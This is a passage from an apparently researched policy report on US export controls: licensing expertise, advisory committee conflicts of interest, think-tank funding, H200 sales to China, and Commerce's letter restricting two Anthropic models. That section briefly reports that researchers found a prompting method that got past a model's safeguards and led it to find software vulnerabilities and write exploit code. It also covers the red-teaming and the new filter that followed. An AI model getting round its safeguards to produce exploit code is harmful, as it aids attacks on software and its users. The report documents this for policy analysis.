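Most of these centres grew out of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The US State Department or the European Union often pays for their work abroad, so they are more likely to train officials from countries that are still building their export control systems than staff from BIS. This training can still help BIS, because customs officers in Malaysia who can recognise a controlled server may stop a diversion that nobody in Washington would have noticed.

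Training exporters can also reduce licensing officers' work, because officers need to ask fewer questions about a complete, correctly classified application. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government-led training and outreach have slowed, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes BIS as engaging less with industry while emphasizing enforcement more. BIS postponed its annual conference for exporters, according to Zheng, whose respondents also complained that they couldn't reach licensing officers by phone. BIS still helps individual companies, and its exporter services office answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal year 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before. Some of these inquiries may have been questions that exporters would once have asked at a conference or an advisory committee meeting.

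### Is there a course on AI, and does it work?

GAO's audit, BIS's annual report and the exporter surveys do not describe any course that teaches licensing officers about AI, though BIS may offer one without announcing it. None of these sources tests whether training has improved officers' decisions. The closest evidence comes from the CSIS survey, in which companies complained that BIS lacked staff with enough expertise in semiconductors. CSIS recommended hiring more officers with that expertise.

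BIS could test a training course fairly cheaply. It could train half its chip-licensing officers in March and the other half in September, and give both groups the same old cases, with the names removed, in June. A panel from several departments would already have agreed on the correct classifications and the main warning signs. If the trained officers made fewer mistakes and took no longer, BIS would have good reason to keep the course. With a small group of officers, only a large improvement would show up clearly, so BIS might have to repeat the test with later groups.

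An outside trainer couldn't run that test alone, because licence files are confidential. Published figures reveal little about the quality of a review. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal powers to publish figures showing that Commerce had approved nearly 879,000 AI chips for Chinese companies over about six months. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether the department had carried out "any serious national security review" first. The totals can't settle this, because they don't include the officers' reasoning or the advice they received.

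### Japan's standing body

Japan has a permanent organisation for part of this work, the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC). It is a non-governmental, non-profit foundation set up in 1989 after a scandal in which a Toshiba subsidiary illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Many of its members are exporting companies.

CISTEC teaches companies and universities how to comply with the controls and holds exams for their export staff. It publishes forms that take an exporter through the control list one technical limit at a time, and it sells information about foreign buyers who may pose a risk. It also collects industry's views on proposed controls and presents them to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which writes the rules and decides on licences.

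If Northfield were Japanese, its export manager might have passed a CISTEC examination and filled in one of its forms before she applied. The ministry's officer would still have to check her answers, but the calculations would be in a familiar format. CISTEC could also keep teaching the same material if the government changed or many of the ministry's staff resigned.

In the United States, law firms, trade associations, universities and BIS's own outreach staff each do some of these jobs. A body like CISTEC would give exporters one place to learn, though its dependence on industry would raise the same questions as a committee of company engineers. It would help BIS's licensing officers less, because CISTEC mainly teaches the people who fill in applications and has no power to clear a backlog.

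### Borrowing an expert

BIS can borrow data-centre experts instead of training its own officers in the subject. The main legal route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and approved non-profit organisations. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more.

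The agency and the home employer agree in writing on who pays. BIS could pay all, part or none of a professor's salary, with her university covering the rest. She could stay on the university's payroll or take a temporary federal appointment. Either way, she would have to follow federal conflict-of-interest rules and could do much of an official's ordinary work, such as reviewing files and drafting rules.

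A professor of data-centre networks on loan to BIS could read Selat's application, ask for the network diagrams and explain to colleagues whether the two sites are linked, and why. She could do the same for the next 50 applications and write a short guide for officers who have never designed a network.

The Act doesn't cover profit-making companies, so BIS can't use it to borrow an engineer from Nvidia or a cloud provider. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who know most about current chips and data centres. An academic who has never run a commercial cluster may know less about how customers hide their work than an engineer who has spent five years trying to detect it.

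Agencies can also bring in experts through fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists in federal agencies for a year, often with the option of a second, and the host agency generally pays. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about AI and other emerging technologies, and pays them from philanthropic grants, which has caused controversy over the funders' influence. Fellows are often earlier in their careers than a professor on loan. They may learn the regulations quickly but be less willing to challenge a senior official's reading of a technical report.

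Lent experts can spend much of a short posting getting started. Other departments review applications in a classified system, and BIS keeps some of its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website. An expert who waits six months for a clearance loses a quarter of a two-year assignment, at least for the cases where intelligence matters most. She also has to learn the regulations from permanent staff who have their own cases to finish.

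When a lent expert's posting ends, BIS loses her memory of past cases. She may remember that it refused a buyer because the cooling plans made no sense, while the written decision mentions only a risk of diversion. Her successor can't simply call her about a new application, because its contents are confidential and she is no longer an official. BIS can limit the loss by pairing her with a permanent officer, having her write up her reasoning on difficult cases, and overlapping her posting with the next one. But BIS also loses knowledge when permanent staff leave, as it did when the employees who knew about its 2016 workforce assessment left.

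### Problems that expertise can and cannot solve

Training helps most when an officer has been assigned a case and has the authority to decide it but doesn't understand the technology. It could reduce wrong classifications, unnecessary document requests, and licence conditions that nobody can check. A lent specialist could do the same for the hardest cases before other staff are trained.

Neither training nor lent experts can replace many missing officers. Suppose 50 officers each finish 600 applications a year, or 30,000 in total. If 15 leave, the other 35 must each finish about 857 to keep up, which is 43 per cent more. A five-day course for all 35 takes 35 working weeks, or about three-quarters of one officer's year. If it then makes everyone 5 per cent faster, the office gains the equivalent of 1.75 officers. After subtracting the time spent in class, the first-year gain is about one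 officer, against 15 lost. The course might still be worthwhile for the mistakes it prevents, but it would do little to reduce the backlog.

Some reviewers lack information that BIS already has. BIS writes reports on how risky a foreign buyer is, but doesn't put them in the system the other departments use to review applications. Energy Department officials told GAO that they did not always know a report existed, so they might not think to search for it. An Energy official with excellent training in data centres could therefore approve a sale to a buyer BIS had already found suspicious, and access to the report would help her more than another course.

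Training could do slightly more about the licence conditions that BIS removed without consulting the departments that had asked for them. If reviewers learned to leave out conditions that only repeat an exporter's promises, BIS would have less to remove. Defense officials discovered the removals by chance, while looking up old licences as precedents. BIS was relying on guidance it had sent the departments in 2014, which those officials called outdated and confusing. They weren't sure the departments had ever agreed to it, and trainers can't teach officials the right procedure until the departments agree on what it is.

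An expert also has little effect on an application once it reaches top officials. The professor on loan might settle the question of Selat's two sites in an afternoon and write a clear recommendation. If Kessler or Lutnick then holds up the licence for reasons of trade policy, her work has saved the staff some time, but Northfield waits just as long.

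## Whose interests do the experts bring with them?

A professor on loan to BIS must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules while she works there. The outside members of BIS's advisory committees do not have to, and neither do the think-tank researchers who brief its officials. Officials who listen to these outside advisers have to work out for themselves what the advisers, or whoever pays them, might gain from the advice.

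### Who sits on the committees

In April 2026 Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told colleagues that the technical advisory boards had for too long been "made up solely of industry voices" (Rep. McCaul's office, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). He was promoting H.R. 8284, his bill to change the boards' membership.

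About a month earlier, on 21 March, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed ten members on ETTAC's page, with an employer for each. BIS's *Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee (METAC)* page did the same in August for a committee that covers materials and factory machinery. Sorting the members by employer gives these counts:

| Listed employer | ETTAC, 21 March 2026 | Materials and Equipment, 19 August 2026 |
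|---|---|---|
| University only | 5 | 0 |
| Company only | 4 | 10 |
| University and company | 1 | 0 |
| Law firm | 0 | 1 |
| Non-profit manufacturing institute | 0 | 1 |
| Think tank | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **12** |

McCaul was wrong about ETTAC, where academics outnumbered company employees. He was much closer to the truth about the Materials and Equipment committee, which had nobody from a university. Half of its members were lawyers or compliance managers, who know more about applying the rules than about designing machinery. ISTAC's members cannot be counted because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not named them when its page was copied on 12 March. BIS has since dropped both committees from its list.

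The count is rough because BIS may not list federal members, and because a professor can own shares in a chip company or consult for one without the list showing it.

McCaul had better grounds for criticising how BIS chooses members. Under the selection rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, Commerce is to seek nominations from a product's manufacturers and anyone else who might suggest good candidates. The rules define a balanced committee as one that reflects the industry's range of company sizes, locations and products, so BIS could meet that standard without appointing any academics. ETTAC's current charter also calls for a balance of "points of view", but it keeps the industry criteria.

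BIS has drawn on a wider range of experts before. The emerging-technology committee it set up in 2008 included university and company researchers, as well as members from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Industry is more strongly represented on some other committees. In a letter to the Biden administration, Sen. Warren's office said corporate lobbyists made up roughly 80 per cent of the industry committees that advise on trade deals.

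Companies grouped together as "industry" also often want opposite things. In 2025 Nvidia attacked the AI diffusion rule, while Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, argued for strong chip controls. Of ETTAC's four company employees, two work for the defence contractors General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin, one for the chip designer Qualcomm and one for Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories. None works for Nvidia, for a leading AI developer or for a big cloud company.

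### Representatives and special government employees

Outside members of a federal advisory committee usually have one of two legal roles. One is the special government employee, in effect a part-time official who gives the government her own best judgment. She normally has to report her finances to the agency, and she commits a crime if she works on a matter that would affect her own or her employer's finances, unless she has a waiver or an exemption applies.

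A representative on an advisory committee speaks for an outside group, such as chip makers. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 219 to Representative Members of Federal Advisory Committees* that representatives "owe their loyalty to outside interests". The Office of Government Ethics explains in *Advisory Committee Members* that most of the ethics rules for officials don't apply to a representative because the government expects her to take her group's side, though some agencies run their own checks.

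Under the charter the Bureau of Industry and Security filed in August 2026, all of ETTAC's non-federal members are representatives. ISTAC's 2025 charter has the same provision.

Suppose one member designs chips for a company that is about to launch a product with a performance density of 5.8, just under the 5.92 limit. BIS asks the committee whether to lower the limit to 5.5. As a representative, she can argue against the change. Conflict-of-interest law doesn't require her to mention the new chip or the shares she owns in her company. She can also say nothing when a colleague overlooks a gap in the rule that her company plans to use. Her nondisclosure agreement forbids her from telling her employer what BIS is considering, but she will still know it when she plans next year's chips.

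If she were a special government employee, she would have reported the shares, and an ethics official would have asked whether the change would affect her company more than its rivals. If so, she would need a waiver to take part. If the change would affect all chip companies about equally, she might not need one, because an exemption lets committee members advise on general rules when their only conflict is their job. Large shareholdings could still disqualify her. Changing the members' status would therefore do more to limit conflicts from their investments than conflicts from their jobs.

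It is harder to see whom ETTAC's professors represent. They might speak for universities, which have a stake in the rules because a laboratory may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign student. But the charter asks for expertise in fields such as AI and quantum computing, and a field of expertise is not an interest group. In 2004, GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* criticised at least three agencies for appointing experts as representatives of their fields. This spared the experts a conflict-of-interest review, even though the agencies wanted them to advise on the government's behalf. The ethics office agreed that some of these appointments were inappropriate. GAO raised the subject again in its 2008 testimony to Congress, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*.

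GAO's criticism predates ETTAC but seems to apply to it. If BIS wants a computer scientist's impartial view of how fast AI chips will improve, it should probably appoint her as a special government employee. If it wants her to speak for universities, it could say so on the committee's page so that readers know how to interpret her advice.

The rules on ties to foreign governments also differ for representatives. A criminal law bars public officials from acting as registered foreign agents, but the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that it doesn't cover representatives. ETTAC's charter had its own ban that did cover them, until BIS dropped it in 2026.

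### Who pays the think tanks?

Think-tank researchers have no seats on ETTAC, but they write much of the public research on chip smuggling and model-weight security. Any conflicts of interest they have usually come from donors.

RAND funded the study of security regimes by Mitch and colleagues with gifts from Open Philanthropy and other supporters and with its own income. RAND chose the subject itself and states that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". Its funding disclosure doesn't include how much Open Philanthropy gave or what share of the study it paid for.

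Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long treated advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. In October 2023 Politico reported that it was funding fellows, through the Horizon Institute, who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told the reporter that the fellows drew attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also thought the licensing rules that people in this network favoured would protect the largest AI developers from competition. Horizon replied that it did not exist to promote any particular policy.

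That December, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy during the year, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. RAND responded that it provides analysis to officials who need it and that funders do not determine its conclusions.

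BIS used the same figure, 10^26, in January 2025 for its control on model weights. It had an obvious reason, since the figure was already government policy. The press reports are evidence that RAND's staff worked on the order, but they don't establish who proposed the number or that Open Philanthropy wanted it.

Open Philanthropy has funded other groups besides RAND. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found CSET, where Khan and Flynn worked. It has also supported AI work at CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where researchers produced the smuggling estimates. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, became president of RAND in 2022. Because the four groups share a donor, an official who consulted all of them might overestimate how independent their opinions were.

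Critics of Open Philanthropy point to its ties with companies that have a stake in AI rules. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Other funders have more direct interests:

| Funder | How its money can reach experts | What it could gain from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | University research programmes, think-tank donations, committee members' salaries | Fewer licences, higher performance limits, controls that also bind foreign rivals |
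| AI developers | Research grants, fellowships, contracts to test models | Tight chip controls on Chinese rivals, light rules on their own models |
| Cloud companies | Free computing for researchers, think-tank donations | Rules that steer foreign customers to American-owned data centres |
| Defence agencies and contractors | Research contracts, think-tank donations, committee members' salaries | Denying technology to rival armed forces while keeping their own suppliers |

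Politico also reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. As with Horizon, a well-regarded intermediary stood between the donor and the fellow. But the companies had a more obvious financial interest in what the Senate did about AI than most philanthropists have.

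RAND does much of its work for the US government and runs research centres for the Defense Department. CNAS and CSIS list defence contractors and technology companies among their donors. A university laboratory that studies chips may get money from both the Pentagon's research agency and a consortium of chip companies in the same year. A laboratory that studies large AI models may need computing donated by a cloud company to run its experiments.

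The interests of a funder, such as a cloud company, can match a respectable security argument. The November 2026 rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States from its new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. A researcher could sincerely believe that American owners are easier to supervise, and her conclusion would still be worth a lot of money to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Her evidence on supervision is the right basis for judging that conclusion, whoever funded her work.

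### Do they all think alike?

Critics of the philanthropic network argue that its donors hire people who already believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and that those people then advise the government, train their successors and review one another's work. The critics don't usually accuse these researchers of writing what donors tell them to. If their argument is right, a donor could keep its promises not to interfere and still get the advice it hoped for.

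Defenders answer that people who worry about a risk are more likely to study it, just as most experts on nuclear smuggling worry about it. They can also point to results that a research group wanting to exaggerate AI's dangers would have had little reason to publish. In January 2024, a month after the reports about its funding, RAND published an experiment by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which teams planned a fictional biological attack. The experiment found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were between teams with access to the chatbots of the time and teams with only the internet.

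Nor do security experts agree about remedies, as RAND found when it interviewed them about model weights.

The critics are more persuasive about which questions get studied. Several detailed papers estimate how many chips smugglers could move. The most recent evidence on the cost of slow licensing includes the two small surveys that trade groups ran or distributed. BIS therefore hears about evasion from researchers whose donors worry about AI, and it hears about delays from companies that want to sell chips. Each side may be reporting honestly, but neither has much reason to fund research into the other's concerns.

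### What each kind of expert can miss

Whether Selat's two data centres are "linked" is an example of a question for which BIS needs more than one kind of adviser. An engineer from a network equipment company could say what the cables between the sites can carry, what they cost and whether a Chinese supplier sells something similar. She might not know about a new training method that needs far less communication between sites. An academic who works on such methods would know about it, but might never have seen how a commercial data centre shares its machines among customers.

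A former intelligence analyst might recognise the tenant's director from an earlier front company, a connection the other two would miss. She might also treat an ordinary corporate structure as suspicious, or recommend refusing the sale without asking whether Selat could buy equivalent servers elsewhere.

The A800's escape from the 2022 rule shows what can go wrong. Company engineers were well placed to see how easily a seller could slow a chip's links. An academic could have estimated how little training performance such a chip would lose. A security specialist might have asked at the start how a seller would get round the limit. It isn't known whether anyone on a committee raised the problem with BIS before the rule came out.

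ETTAC's March 2026 membership list included people who know products and people who know science. Its two defence contractors may employ people who know the threat, but no listed member came from a think tank or an intelligence agency. McCaul's bill would reserve a place for national security experts. They would also bring interests, since many former officials now work for defence contractors, consultancies, or think tanks that take money from those contractors and consultancies.

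### Disclosure, balance, recusal and dissent

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, published *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* in 1989. The study suggests that how strict the rules are should depend on what a committee does and how well officials can allow for its members' bias.

By that test, BIS has reason to be stricter than it used to be. If former officials are right that it has lost its main expert on chips, the remaining staff will find it harder to tell when a chip company's employee is exaggerating. According to a 2023 report by McCaul's majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, current and former officers told the committee's staff that BIS struggled with its security mission because it sits in a department meant to increase exports. An agency that leans towards exporters is less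 likely to notice when its advisers do too. The officers' complaint fits BIS in 2023 better than in 2025, when it kept more distance from companies.

Disclosure would be the cheapest reform. BIS could publish each member's grants, consulting work and large shareholdings alongside their employer, and think tanks could state how much each donor paid towards a study. But officials might not know how much to discount the advice they hear. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people guessing didn't adjust enough for it. Officials who know chips would probably do better than these volunteers, which is another reason to keep such officials.

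The law already requires balance, including for ETTAC, but it leaves agencies a lot of freedom in how they find members. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* notes that they don't have to advertise for nominations. ETTAC has ten listed members and room for 50, so BIS could add security specialists, cloud engineers and critics of export controls without removing anyone, if enough of them could get the clearances. BIS would still have to decide which differences matter, because a professor, a think-tank analyst and a former official may have different employers but funding from the same foundation.

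Recusal, in which a member steps aside from a question that affects her finances, works best on narrow questions. Suppose BIS asks ETTAC about export controls on a new deposition machine, which lays thin films of material on a chip. The one listed member whose title mentions deposition works for Applied Materials, which sells such machines. If he stepped aside, the company would lose its influence over the advice, but the committee would have to do without the person who probably knows most about the subject. He could still answer factual questions and leave before the others decided what to recommend. On a rule that affects the whole chip industry, though, almost everyone with recent commercial experience would have to leave. Recusal also doesn't stop a member from keeping a subject off the agenda by never mentioning it.

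Publishing dissents would let outsiders see whether members split according to their employers' interests. Under the charter that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed for ISTAC in 2025, the committee's annual report covers recommendations "agreed on by the Committee", so an objection that did not persuade the other members could easily go unreported. BIS could publish the vote and a short unclassified summary of each side's reasons. It could leave out names if members feared trouble with their employers, but that would make it harder to check who had an interest in the result. If all the members already held the same view, there would be no dissent to publish, and if a disagreement depended on intelligence about Chinese buyers, BIS would have to remove the reasons and publish only the vote.

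## How much does expert advice count when political leaders decide?

Better disclosure and broader committees help only if decision-makers use the advice. President Trump or members of his cabinet made the final decision in three cases between September 2025 and June 2026. In these cases, the government made it possible to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China, adopted and then suspended a rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, and restricted two of Anthropic's models by private letter.

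### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must pass through the United States for inspection, where the government collects a 25 per cent duty on them. Before the announcement, BIS had applied a presumption of denial to chips of this class, so it refused applications unless the seller showed a strong reason for approval. Chinese customers could get only weaker Nvidia chips such as the H20.

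Officials who favoured the sales argued that the bans had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that Huawei's were becoming good enough for many uses. They said Chinese developers would have less reason to switch to Chinese chips if they could buy Nvidia's H200, and that the United States would keep its lead by holding back Nvidia's newer designs, Blackwell and Rubin.

Opponents pointed to the chip's power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published an analysis the day before Trump's announcement. Its researchers said the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20 and warned that Chinese developers could use it to build supercomputers close to the best American ones, though at higher cost. The analysis probably came too late to change the decision, although the researchers may have briefed officials earlier.

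The two sides mostly agreed about the chip but disagreed about how China would respond. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese regulators considered letting companies import the H200 only if they also invested in Chinese chips. Under that rule, the sales would add to China's computing power without taking many customers from Huawei. Chip engineers can calculate how much computing power a shipment adds, but they have no special insight into what Chinese regulators will do.

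BIS put the announcement into law on 15 January 2026 through a final rule, issued without prior public comment under an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act. BIS mentions no advisory committee in its explanation. Because BIS had cancelled the previous autumn's committee meetings, members had no formal occasion to discuss the sales before Trump announced them, though officials may have consulted some of them privately.

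The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read from and write to its working memory. In the debate over the H20, outside researchers had criticized BIS's 2023 chip limits for leaving it out. Their criticism may have influenced the new limit.

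The limits also fit particular products. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s on AMD's published figures, which puts it under the TPP limit by less than 1 per cent. The drafters probably knew which chips they wanted to allow and then set the limits just above them. Setting the limits required technical knowledge, but the President had already made the main choice.

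To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify several things:

- Exports will not delay any order from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them.
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product, measured in TPP, as American customers have received since it went on sale.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no such user will get remote access to them.
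- The buyer checks its customers, and the exporter has given BIS a list of any who will rent the chips from China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is based there.
- A data centre that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

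The condition on weights is notable because BIS had already stopped enforcing its general control on them. The cap could allow many chips into China, up to a million H200s if American customers had received two million.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips sent straight from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial, so they have to go through the United States first. Chips for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia also face a presumption of denial, even though the same company could apply under the easier policy for a data centre in Shanghai.

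Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese customers. Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), which draws on Nvidia's quarterly report, says that the government had allowed small quantities for named Chinese customers since February. These sales brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia had also written off $0.4 billion over six months for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments. Chinese companies may therefore have received far fewer than the 879,000 AI chips that Commerce approved for them. On these figures, the sales had added little to China's computing power by July and can't have taken much business from Huawei.

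### What a laboratory can certify

Testing is the only part of the H200 rule that gives outside experts a formal job. The laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and be free of Chinese control. It can't have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee. It also needs enough expertise to check the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect speed. BIS does not list accreditation as a requirement, but it can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

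The laboratory can test a sample, as long as it chooses the sample itself. Suppose Northfield, the fictional server maker, has a licence to send 800 H200s to Shanghai, and the laboratory picks 40 at random. If someone has swapped 80 of the 800 for a faster model, the laboratory has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If someone has swapped only eight, the chance falls to about one in three, but small substitutions also matter less.

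The results describe how a chip performed with the software it had when it was tested. This is enough for the H200, which Nvidia sells at full speed. If a company used software to slow a faster chip until it passed, a customer might later remove the restriction. A laboratory could look for that weakness, but BIS asks it only to confirm the performance figures.

Testing a chip can't show the laboratory whether the buyer in Shanghai supplies the Chinese military, whether the buyer's checks on its own customers work, or whether an American customer is waiting longer because of the sale. To assess those certifications, BIS has to rely on the exporter's evidence and any checks it makes itself. The facts the laboratory does verify were also the least disputed, since Nvidia publishes the H200's specifications and both sides used them.

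### A rule traded for rare earths

When BIS put a Chinese company on the Entity List, the restrictions did not cover the company's legally separate subsidiaries abroad unless BIS listed them too. This was a well-known gap, because a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS described publishing one rule after another to add such companies.

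On 29 September 2025 it closed the gap with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied the same restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. The Treasury had long used the same test for its sanctions. The rule adds listed owners' shares together, so it would cover Selat's Chinese tenant if one listed company held 30 per cent of it and another held 20 per cent.

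BIS consulted Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury before issuing the rule. It took public comments only afterwards, until 29 October, and the government's website shows 29 of them. BIS asked in particular whether the ownership threshold should be lower than 50 per cent. Outside experts who study Chinese company records could help answer this by estimating how many firms a 25 per cent threshold would add, and how many owners would sell down to 49 per cent to escape the existing one.

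On 30 October, the day after the deadline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a Fox Business interview that the government would suspend the rule for a year. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025) notes that the news did not come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and that the White House confirmed it two days later in a single sentence. BIS then issued the formal suspension, which took effect on 10 November. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), BIS wrote that it had not considered the comments and would save them for future rules, and it did not mention trade talks.

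According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the press widely reported that the suspension was part of an exchange. China agreed to suspend its October 2025 controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Later events support that account. In September 2026 Bessent announced that the trade truce would run until 10 January 2027. On 9 November, a day before the Affiliates Rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension to the same date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS again left the comments aside.

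The restrictions on Selat's tenant would have begun in September 2025 and stopped six weeks later, and would be due to start again in January 2027, although the tenant's owners never changed. Even an irrefutable comment in favour of a 25 per cent threshold would have made no difference in the meantime, because the comments were about how to write the rule and the negotiators were deciding whether to have one at all.

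Outside experts had even less to work with on the draft chip-licensing rule that the government withdrew in March 2026. Because the draft never became a published rule, the public had no official text to comment on. Researchers can't check whether officials had taken up their proposals, or whether officials dropped the draft because of a technical flaw, a trade concern or a disagreement between departments. When BIS published its remote-access rule that November, it again took comments only after the rule was in force.

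### A letter to one company

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to prompt Fable that got around its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

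Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply and did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the document as an is-informed letter. Lawyers have questioned whether Commerce could use one in this way. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, while his order covered foreign nationals everywhere. The essay also questions whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreigner use a model over the internet, since the user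 never receives the weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection. Commerce might reply that a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers.

Other departments had no formal part in Commerce's decision to send the letter that led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide. Defense, Energy and State would have reviewed an ordinary application to export 100 servers, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the letter and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

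Kessler declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the model with the White House. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the AI testing centre within Commerce. It is unclear whether CAISI had tested Amazon's method before Lutnick signed the letter.

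Anthropic says that before Fable's launch, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None found a way to unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. After the letter, Anthropic tested eight other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, and that all eight could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside laboratory with the report and access to the models could have checked it.

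Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back in service the next day.

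By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the technical case for the original restriction was weak. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help its evaluators and computing power for their tests. The new filter and the promises came together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to Commerce.

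### Could a committee have met in time?

ETTAC, BIS's committee on emerging technology, was the obvious advisory body to ask. Its calendar could hardly have been worse:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | ETTAC's scheduled meeting |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick sends his letter |
| 21 June | ETTAC's charter expires |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for approved organisations |
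| 30 June | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| 6 August | BIS files ETTAC's new charter |

Agencies normally have to announce a committee meeting 15 days ahead. If BIS had published a notice on the day of the launch, ETTAC could have met on 24 June at the earliest, three days after its charter expired. Agencies may give shorter notice in exceptional circumstances if they explain why, so BIS could have called a meeting between 12 and 21 June. By then it would have been too late to advise on whether to send the letter, but the committee could still have advised on what Anthropic should have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

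BIS didn't need a committee to get outside advice. FACA applies to advice from groups, so an official could have called a security researcher that afternoon and asked whether other models could do what Amazon had described. CAISI was also better equipped than ETTAC to answer that question, which required testing. ETTAC, a committee of ten people with other jobs, would have had to ask someone else to run the tests.

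Speed is a good reason for not consulting the public before restricting a model. If the model could help attackers do serious damage, a notice inviting comments on its weakness would also tell them where to look. The argument has less force once the restriction is in place, because answering questions then would not delay it. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick who had carried out the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same ability and what would persuade Commerce to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

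### Policy by private letter

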